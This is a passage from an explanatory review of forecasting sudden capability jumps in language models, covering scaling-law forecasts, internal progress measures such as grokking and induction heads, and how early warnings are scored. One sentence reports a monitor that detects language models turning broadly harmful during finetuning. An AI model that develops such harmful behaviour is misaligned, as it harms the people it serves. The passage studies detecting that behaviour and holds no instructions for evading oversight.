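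Ruan and colleagues usually tested their method by fitting the curve on the 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 8 × 10²² operations. They then predicted the other 30, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had used ten times as much. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up in this test, which was harder than those most methods in this field have faced.

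Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, using only weaker models. Programming scores were especially useful. The method needs no training once the general scores exist. In one of their experiments, 12 well-chosen models worked about as well as 47.

The method has trouble predicting an ability that no public model has. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to models that were mostly poor at the tasks, but some had already begun to improve. In arithmetic, so many of the 47 models were close to perfect that the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value. Wu and Lo object that methods of this kind usually include models from beyond the threshold and so do not predict emergence. If the target model doesn't exist yet, the forecaster also has to predict its general scores first, using earlier models in its family.

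General scores may also be a poor guide to a specific ability. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), the general factor behind test scores grows strongly with model size, but the part specific to each test grows unevenly and sometimes hardly at all. Missing results are another problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a public table of 84 models and 133 tests in which 77% of the entries were blank. Its method for filling the gaps outperformed observational scaling laws on that table, but the paper recommends those laws for predicting a stronger model from weaker ones.

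### Why forecasts of task scores often fail

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced a difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

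Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions followed compute in five model families. On a science test called ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when results were measured by the log probability of the right answer. After the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1 across the options, only about 40% did. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further, and other tests showed the same pattern. The Brier score did not solve the problem, since it also depends on the wrong options. The fluctuations don't cancel over a whole test either, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change which option is most likely. The researchers suggest forecasting every wrong option separately, but at a given probability for the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by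 several orders of magnitude.

Problems are also common on other kinds of test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

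A trend in one experiment may not appear in another. In one study, CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as loss improved, while in a second study they followed a clean curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on the same text for both, but the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed only two projects, so 39% is not a general success rate, and they say better techniques may improve it.

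Some forecasts may fail because the small models were badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied models with 4 to 268 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They could not estimate a reliable trend even in the loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Smaller models are more sensitive to these settings, so careless tuning can make them perform worse than they could and distort the slope of the trend. Even with careful tuning, small errors grow when a forecaster extends the curve a long way.

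Forecasts are much better once the ability has begun to appear. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy on 12 tests directly from compute. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, the average error was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than first predicting a measure such as loss and then converting it to accuracy, because each step adds error. But they fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results, made from models with a thousandth of the compute, was also for an ability that smaller models already had.

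Most tests of these methods also use tasks that researchers already know larger models can do. Snell and colleagues chose their four main tests for this reason, and van Adrichem and colleagues excluded cases where every model in the family scored zero from their main results. Such experiments can show how far a forecast misses the threshold, but they show little about how often a method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

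### Choosing a method

If several models already score at least a few points above chance, the simplest choice is to fit accuracy directly to compute and extrapolate by less than a factor of ten. If the models score zero, the choice depends on what the forecaster can obtain. PassUntil needs an automatic check and attempts that take little compute. Hints need worked solutions, and fine-tuning needs training examples and access to the model's parameters. An outsider who can only test public models can use observational scaling laws if some of those models have begun to show the ability.

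Forecasters using a multiple-choice test can score easy and hard questions separately to see whether a flat average hides changes in either group. An extrapolation from the two groups deserves little weight unless the forecaster chose the groups and the type of curve beforehand.

In January, none of the invented company's models can find flaws in unfamiliar software. PassUntil is a natural first choice, because a program can often check whether a reported flaw is real, and small models can make many attempts on short pieces of code. The company could also show its models the first part of written accounts of old flaws and measure how much they need to see before they can work out the rest. It should use accounts that were not in the training data, since a model might otherwise remember the ending.

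The forecaster can practise on a different ability that the company's largest model has recently gained, by hiding that model's results and predicting them from the smaller models' results. The error gives a rough idea of how much to trust the same method on software flaws. If PassUntil gives a midpoint of 1.6 × 10²³ operations and hints give 10²⁴, the company should report both figures and have its security ready before training nears the lower one.

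## What changes inside a network before its ability jumps

The forecasts described so far rely on models' outputs. Researchers often look for a precursor inside a network by using a progress measure, a number calculated from the network's internal state that changes steadily while the score stays flat. In a few small networks, such measures explain the jump well.

### Learning parities

The simplest case is a task called sparse parity. A network receives a string of, say, 50 random bits and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It isn't told which three positions matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets. A set with two right positions and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time.

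In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of small network on such puzzles. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time, then fell quickly to zero. In a million runs, no network solved the puzzle much faster than usual. This suggests that training wasn't trying combinations at random until it hit the right one, even though the error curve looks that way, because a random search would sometimes succeed early. Solving times also depended mainly on the starting parameters (or weights), and changing the examples made little difference.

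Training makes progress all along. Each step adjusts every weight, and on average the adjustments are larger for weights on the bits that matter. Barak and colleagues analyse a single artificial neuron whose weights all start equal. By their formula, if two bits out of 51 matter, the average first adjustment is 49 times as large for a relevant weight as for an irrelevant one. A small batch of examples is too noisy to show this difference reliably, but the effect builds up over many steps.

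To explain why the error stays flat even while the weights are changing, Barak and colleagues study an idealised network that multiplies several sums together, one for each relevant bit. Each relevant weight grows faster when the other relevant weights are larger. With three relevant bits and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight *w* grows at the rate *w*², so *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The weight reaches 2 halfway to that point, 10 after 90% of the time and 100 after 99%. Until the relevant weights outweigh the combined effect of the many irrelevant ones, the network's answers are close to random guesses. Barak and colleagues prove that as the input strings get longer, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

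The researchers' progress measure is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. It rose steadily while the error was flat, and it behaved differently when the answers were random noise. They got the measure from theory, so they did not need to analyze the inside of a successful network to find it, but they already knew about the jumps they were trying to explain.

### Grokking on modular addition

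Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did take a network apart. They trained a small one to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these, but generalised to the other sums only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. From the finished network's weights, they worked out that it adds by rotation:

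1. Each number becomes an angle on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn.
2. The network combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities from trigonometry.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of the result. If *c* is right, what remains is a whole number of turns, and the cosine has its highest possible value, 1.
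4. It adds up the cosines from several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The answer 7 gets a cosine of 1 at every frequency. At frequency 1, the wrong answer 8 gets 0.998, which is almost as good. The network separates the two answers more widely by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 8 gets about −2.

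Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by deleting parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss a lot, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. They then based two progress measures on these deletions. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive this deletion, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

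| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network has already learned the rotation method before the jump. Test loss drops during cleanup, when weight decay, which pushes weights to be small, removes the memorised answers that had been interfering. Weight decay favours rotation because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, but Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so it can't be the only possible cause.

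Nobody could have used these two measures to predict this jump, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which the researchers learned from the finished network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences in the starting weights favour some frequencies over others, so another run may use a different set. Even with the right frequencies, Nanda and colleagues had no rule for how far restricted loss must fall before the test score jumps, and they write that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

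### Two attention heads that copy a pattern

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, which is an attention head in an earlier layer. For example, a model might read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. At each position, the model holds a list of numbers that at first represents only the token and its position. The previous-token head adds information about the token just before it, so the list at "sat" now also records that "cat" came before. In the later layer, the induction head compares the second "cat" with these records, gives most of its attention to "sat", and copies it into the prediction.

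Without the previous-token head, the information at "sat" would not show that "sat" followed "cat". Attending to the first "cat" instead would not help, because this kind of model processes text from left to right, and the information at that position does not include what came next.

This explains why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads, no bump in the loss curve and little learning from context in models with only one layer. The bump is a short period when the loss falls faster than it did just before. During the rest of training, the fall only slows. When they changed the architecture so that a single head could mix in information from the previous token, one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models started to do so earlier than usual. Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their learning from context.

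The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not delete heads from their full-scale models, so they could show only that the heads and the ability appeared together. Another possible explanation they suggest is that a model may learn to combine its layers in general at this point in training, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms for using context.

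In this case, researchers knew the precursor before they studied the jump, because many of them had described the two-head circuit in an earlier paper on small models. They did not use it to forecast the jump, but Howe (2026) has since tested the previous-token head as a timed warning in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

### Grammar in BERT

The next case involves a more realistic ability, learned by the masked language model BERT. BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied when these heads form. They already knew what to measure, because researchers had found such heads in fully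 trained BERT models by 2019.

In three BERT training runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. Later in the drop, accuracy began to rise sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous scores, so the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised does not explain them.

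Chen and colleagues tested whether the structure causes the ability by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows the average results after 100,000 steps.

| Attention structure | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
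| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither sharp rise clearly appeared. This is better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. But these models still learned some grammar, since they scored above the 50% expected from guessing on BLiMP, and the penalty used to suppress the structure may have harmed them in other ways too.

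Encouraging the structure didn't improve the model's grammar, and it made the model considerably worse at its main task. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the amount of structure didn't correlate with grammatical ability either. The appearance of the structure may therefore be a useful sign that grammar is about to improve, but the amount of structure is a poor predictor of how good the grammar will be.

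Brief suppression helped slightly, though the advantage disappeared with longer training. If suppression lasted too long, the sudden rise in structure never came, even after Chen and colleagues removed the penalty. By then the model had found another way to lower the loss, at around step 6,000. Models turned out worst when the researchers removed the penalty during that change. A developer who alters a training run in the middle of a jump may therefore do lasting damage.

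### The local learning coefficient

In all these cases, researchers understood the task or knew which structure to look for. The invented company's researchers lack this knowledge. Nobody has described a circuit for finding flaws in unfamiliar software, so they wouldn't know which attention heads to watch.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the local learning coefficient, which can be used without knowing the network's mechanism in advance. It describes how freely the parameters can change without making the loss much worse. If *V* is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then as ε shrinks, *V* shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ (leaving out a logarithmic factor), where λ is the local learning coefficient.

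Suppose a model has one parameter *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss is within ε of its minimum when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Adding a second parameter that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. A lower λ means that more changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and roughly that the model is simpler.

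Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient for a real network by making small random changes to its parameters and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network that is still training has not reached, but the estimates were stable throughout training.

Researchers followed a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They treated plateaus in the coefficient's curve as boundaries between stages, then looked for matching changes in the model.

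| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows another |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no major change |

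Hoogland and colleagues identified these stages after the run had finished, by smoothing the curve, locating its plateaus and then searching for an interpretation. Someone watching a live run would find it harder to tell a real plateau from a brief pause. The coefficient also does not show which ability is coming. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main change in the fifth stage as unknown.

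A change during the second stage could be useful for early warning. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write and read information in a shared format before any measurable change in what they attended to or in the model's output. But the researchers picked out those heads because they already knew which ones ended up in the circuit. Similar stages appeared in runs with different seeds, although Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that they are universal.

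They also trained a much smaller network, with about 50,000 parameters, to work out a linear relationship from examples in its input. The coefficient fell during two of the later stages, when the network was still improving on typical inputs but getting worse on unusually large ones. The coefficient can thus reveal changes, including harmful ones, that the average score does not show.

### Results from larger models

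These changes are harder to observe in larger models because researchers often have to rely on the checkpoints a developer has published, which can be far apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, notes that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments hold for large-scale pretraining, but it does find the same order of events in other settings. For example, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) saw attention circuits for recalling facts form while factual knowledge was on a plateau, before it improved rapidly.

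*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. In all three, induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training. Xu also measured how varied each head's output was across 2,000 test sequences. In one head of the Pythia model, this measure had risen tenfold by 0.5 billion training tokens, but the head did not meet the standard for an induction head until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. Xu calls this a twelvefold lead, but the previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion tokens, so the head could have met the standard soon after that, and the true lead could be as little as twofold.

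The measure also rises when a head specialises in something else, so a rise alone is not enough to identify which ability is forming. Heads may also change roles, so a monitor that tracks only a few chosen heads could miss the ability. The circuit that first performed induction and the final one shared only about a third of their combined heads. In one model, the two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely stopped performing induction by the end of training.

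Internal changes can be abrupt. In OLMo 1B, an open model, the share of attention heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMoE, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same data, the rise was gradual. In both models the rise came long after induction heads had formed, so a sudden internal change doesn't necessarily mean that the ability induction heads support is about to appear.

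*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters in total. Each of its layers contains many small sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. After the loss on a group of training texts had levelled off, the model increasingly used the same experts for different texts in the group. This similarity tracked accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry, with correlations above 0.92 in absolute value, and was a much more reliable guide than training loss.

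The result is less useful for forecasting than those correlations suggest. Li and colleagues had only ten checkpoints, and calculated the correlations only from those after accuracy began its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over a few checkpoints will correlate strongly. To show local grokking, they also grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly. This grouping makes each group's accuracy jump at its checkpoint, whatever happens inside the network.

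A network may form the first parts of a mechanism but never gain the full ability. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models on prompts containing labelled examples. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, and both increasingly refrained from copying when no label was repeated. The last part, choosing the right label when each had appeared only once, developed in the 7-billion-parameter model by 630 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model had the two earlier parts but still could not do this after 4 trillion tokens, so a forecast based on those parts would have been a false alarm.

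## Turning an internal sign into a scored forecast

A precursor can still be useful after one false alarm, but forecasters need to know how often its warnings are wrong and how early the correct ones come. To find out, researchers have to issue many warnings and compare each with what the network then does.

### What to decide before the run

Accuracy can swing so much during training that the date of a jump depends on how the forecaster defines it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a network whose accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but didn't stay there until step 11,900. A warning at step 5,000 would be 4,100 steps late by the first date and 6,900 steps early by the second. Howe initially dated the jump to when a run reached half of its own highest score, but one outlier late in a Pythia run spoiled that measure. Howe replaced it with a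 fixed score that the model must reach on two tests in a row.

The forecast should also give a range of dates and its measured coverage, the share of runs in which the jump falls inside the range. Howe sets the range by split conformal prediction. The forecaster predicts the jump in some calibration runs, sorts the errors by size, then makes the range wide enough to cover most of them. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the standard formula takes the largest of the 15 errors. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a paper on planning radiotherapy, explains that the range will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, but only if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. A run with a different learning rate may not be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

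Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the network never gains the ability. These are hard to collect because a network that hasn't jumped when training stops might have jumped with more training, so a warning about it might have been right. Howe therefore also trains networks that cannot gain the ability, for example by removing from the data everything that would teach it.

The last requirement is a blind test. The forecaster fixes and publishes every threshold and range before training new networks, then scores the forecasts once. Otherwise, the forecaster could easily adjust a threshold until it fits the existing runs.

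### Forecasts from early loss and training settings

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict from the first 400 steps of training whether a network would grok by step 10,000. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the training loss and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. The settings with strong early oscillations were broadly those that led to high final accuracy.

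A researcher could use this to abandon unpromising runs after 4% of the training. But Notsawo and colleagues did not predict when a network would grok, and they set no threshold for an alarm, so there is no false-alarm rate to report. They also found it hard to say which networks had failed, so they estimated how long grokking usually takes with a given amount of training data and gave up on a network 1,000 steps after that. They acknowledge that some of these networks might still have grokked.

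For induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, a forecaster can estimate the date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use only the batch size *B*, which is the number of passages the model processes before each update, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each passage:

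steps until induction heads appear ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 2,800 steps, while the observed average over three seeds was about 3,200. Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986, and the number of parameters made no significant difference. The correlation is so high partly because the settings varied enormously, from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Predictions for single runs could still have sizeable errors. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, it usually explained 80 to 90% of the variation.

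They also studied whether induction heads form at all. In semi-artificial text where 10% of tokens repeated an earlier token, the heads formed if the token after the repeat matched the one that followed the earlier token at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched only 10% or 20% of the time.

A similar formula exists for grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, wait until a network has memorised its training examples, then calculate how long weight decay will take to shrink the weights to the size at which networks of that kind generalise:

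delay ≈ ln(*V*₁/*V*₂) / (2 × κ × learning rate × weight decay)

*V*₁ is the sum of the squared weights at memorisation, *V*₂ is the sum when the network generalises, and κ is a measured constant, about 0.24 for their one-layer transformer. If the sum has to fall to a tenth of *V*₁, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the delay is about 4,800 steps. Truong and colleagues set the constants using one training set-up, then predicted the delays of 26 runs with other settings. Those delays differed by a factor of up to 41, and the average error was 17.7%. There was little room to do better, since delays vary by about 20% between runs that differ only in seed. But the formula assumes that the network will grok and gives only the length of the delay, so forecasters can't use it to predict whether a jump will happen.

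### Forecasting each run separately

The formula for induction heads predicts that they will form at the same point in training in every run with the same settings. To predict the differences between such runs, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, using an artificial language in which sequences often repeated. Another 15 networks could not develop induction heads, ten because they saw the same language without the repetition and five because they had only one layer.

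A model counted as having made the jump when its advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats (the unit of training loss), which means about seven times the probability for the right token. Induction heads depend on a first-layer attention head that attends to the previous token, so the warning came when such a head gave that token enough of its attention.

The 30 networks jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order of the warnings closely matched the order of the jumps, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The warning came a median of 975 steps before the jump, which is about 15% of the training steps up to that point. None of the 15 blocked networks set off the warning.

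Howe compared this with a rule that gives a warning when training loss falls below a certain value, choosing the value with hindsight to make the rule as strong as possible. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps and in at least one run the warning came after the jump, so the rule was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, and by that standard the precursor did no better than the loss. Lead time should therefore be reported alongside a correlation or a count of successful alarms. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks a model's internal activity for broad harmful behaviour. In 20 of the 24 runs that turned harmful, it gave the alarm at or before the checkpoint where the behaviour passed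 a set level, but that count doesn't separate advance warnings from simultaneous ones.

Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set the range, which put the jump 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning. The jump fell within that range in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it blind on two new set-ups, each with ten new networks that could jump and three that could not.

| Blind test | Jumps inside the range | Median lead | False alarms |
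|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

These are good results for a rule that Howe expected to fail, but the sample is small. Even a range that covers only 74% of jumps would contain ten out of ten about once in 20 tries.

### A language designed to cause false alarms

In the first languages, a network gained nothing from looking at the previous token unless the text contained repetition. This made the warning look more reliable than it was. Howe built another language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so attention to previous tokens was useful even when nothing repeated. Ten networks trained on a version without repetition could not develop induction heads, but all ten set off the warning, at steps between 650 and 4,400.

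Howe had predicted this failure and chosen a remedy beforehand, a combined rule that gives a warning only if, at the same test, the previous-token head has formed and the model has begun to copy slightly better. The rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In ten others that could jump, the warnings came in the same order as the jumps, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early progress at copying would not have been enough by itself. In the original 30 runs it had no useful relation to when the jump came, and in the new language it briefly set off false alarms in two of ten runs.

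The remedy worked because Howe knew what else an induction head requires. Someone who knew only that an internal signal correlated with an ability wouldn't know what to add.

### The proportional rule

The delay between warning and jump depends on the training settings, so a fixed delay of 975 steps cannot be right for every run. In Howe's experiments, halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs with different languages and settings, the warning typically came after 84.3% of the steps leading up to the jump. The jump is therefore forecast at 1.19 times the step of the warning, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times that step.

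For a warning at step 5,000, the proportional rule puts the jump near step 5,950, with a range of about 5,550 to 6,800. The fixed rule gives a range of 5,825 to 6,125. The proportional range is about four times as wide, and someone who needs 1,000 steps to prepare can't be sure of having them.

Howe found the proportion by looking back at finished runs, then fixed the range and tested it blind at a new learning rate. All five jumps fell inside the range, and no blocked network gave a false alarm. Five runs is a small sample, and Howe has no tested explanation for the proportion. One hypothesis is that the different things a network could learn compete to shape its weights. The proportion might differ for another ability or architecture.

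### Changing the training recipe

Howe had developed these methods on 466 grokking runs, in which small networks learned modular arithmetic or recognised handwritten digits. Many of the runs included changes designed to speed up or delay grokking. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), also by Howe, limiting the overall size of the weights made networks grok a median of 8.6 times sooner. Rewarding a network for representing sums with the same answer in similar ways also made it grok sooner. Across the 466 runs, such changes altered the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

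Forecasting worked well on the digits when the training recipe stayed the same. A rule that combined several measurements gave a median warning time of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe tuned the rules on ordinary runs and applied them to altered ones, the same rule lost most of its warning time. It relied partly on weight size to avoid false alarms, and the alterations had changed how weight size related to grokking. A rule based on weight size alone had a median warning time of zero.

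A simpler measurement of the structure in the network's internal representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. The best compromise combined it with limits on weight size taken from Howe's earlier work on the mechanism rather than from tuning. This combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no jumps.

Other predictors failed outright. On one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5% or below, because some blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to grok. Thresholds tuned on arithmetic did not work on digits, or vice versa. One probe that didn't require the right answers gave 34,200 steps of warning in its first validation, but a planned follow-up on new runs showed that it was mostly detecting whether Howe had altered the training.

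These failures matter for AI companies because they often change their training recipes. A company could tune a monitor on last year's model, get no warning from it on this year's, and wrongly conclude that no jump was coming.

### Why most warnings of a rare jump are wrong

The chance that a given warning is wrong depends on how common jumps are, not just on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 training runs, and 20 of them will jump. A detector that catches every jump gives 20 correct warnings. If it also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 runs, that adds 49 wrong ones. So 49 of the 69 warnings, or 71%, are wrong.

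After a warning like this, the chance of a jump still rises from 2% to 29%. That could justify some extra tests, though probably not abandoning an expensive run.

Real detectors can do much worse. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reported lead times and false alarms together two months before Howe wrote that earlier work had never scored its warnings as forecasts. Wang and colleagues track the probabilities a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fit a simple linear model to how these change. The alarm goes off when the linear model's error is more than ten times its usual level in two successive stretches of training.

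On new seeds, the alarm caught four of the five networks that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the 12 that did not, so only four of its ten warnings were right. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to three but caught only two jumps, while a looser one caught all five but gave 11 false alarms. On another set of seeds, the original rule rarely went off and caught no jumps.

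The next table shows how often warnings would be right if jumps were more or less common.

| Detector | Half of runs jump | 1 in 10 jumps | 1 in 50 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every jump, 5% false alarms | 95% | 69% | 29% |
| Catches 80% of jumps, 50% false alarms (the rates found by Wang and colleagues) | 62% | 15% | 3% |

Howe's combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked networks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, if 1 run in 50 jumped, only about 19% of warnings would be right.

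### From small networks to large ones

Howe's blind tests cover one ability, induction, in small networks that learned artificial languages. Public checkpoints of larger models give some support, since the previous-token head formed before the model could copy in seven sets of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. OLMo-2 had the head after 1 billion training tokens, when it could not yet copy, and could copy by 21 billion. No checkpoints in between were tested, so the head may have formed long before copying or only shortly before.

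Public checkpoints also can't show whether the method predicts differences between seeds. All five Pythia sets jumped at the same checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens. This is expected from Aoyama and colleagues' formula because the sets used the same batch and context sizes.

Forecasting is harder for a company with a new frontier model, because most of the abilities that worry developers, such as finding software flaws, have no known precursor. The company also can't afford to train its largest model 30 times to see how much the date of a jump varies.

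Howe thinks the most useful step would be to build a collection of blocked runs, in which the company trains small models without any material on software flaws. It could then check whether a proposed warning signal appears anyway. Some of these models should have another reason to develop the signal, such as plenty of ordinary debugging work.

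## Why the moment of a jump is hard to predict

A forecaster can be right that a jump is coming and still have little idea when it will happen. Sometimes the measurements are too coarse, as when very different S-curves fit the same near-chance scores. Converting a training loss into a calendar date adds more error. Better measurements would help with both problems, but they won't help much if the date depends on luck, or if the model already has the ability and nobody has found the prompt that brings it out.

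### Luck during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looked for when each of its Pythia runs, ten per model size, gained each of four simple abilities. The model had to copy the last token of a string after the prompt repeated the rest of it, finish a word that had appeared earlier ("atten" followed by "tion"), continue a numbered list, and complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers counted an ability as present once the model gave the right token a higher probability than any other.

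Runs of the same size learned to copy at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Luck seems to matter less for some abilities. Even small models learned early to finish a repeated word, and the slowest of Howe's first 30 networks needed only 31% more steps than the fastest to develop induction heads.

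All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain these jumps, because the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. But each test used a single prompt. Models solved different prompts for the same task at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

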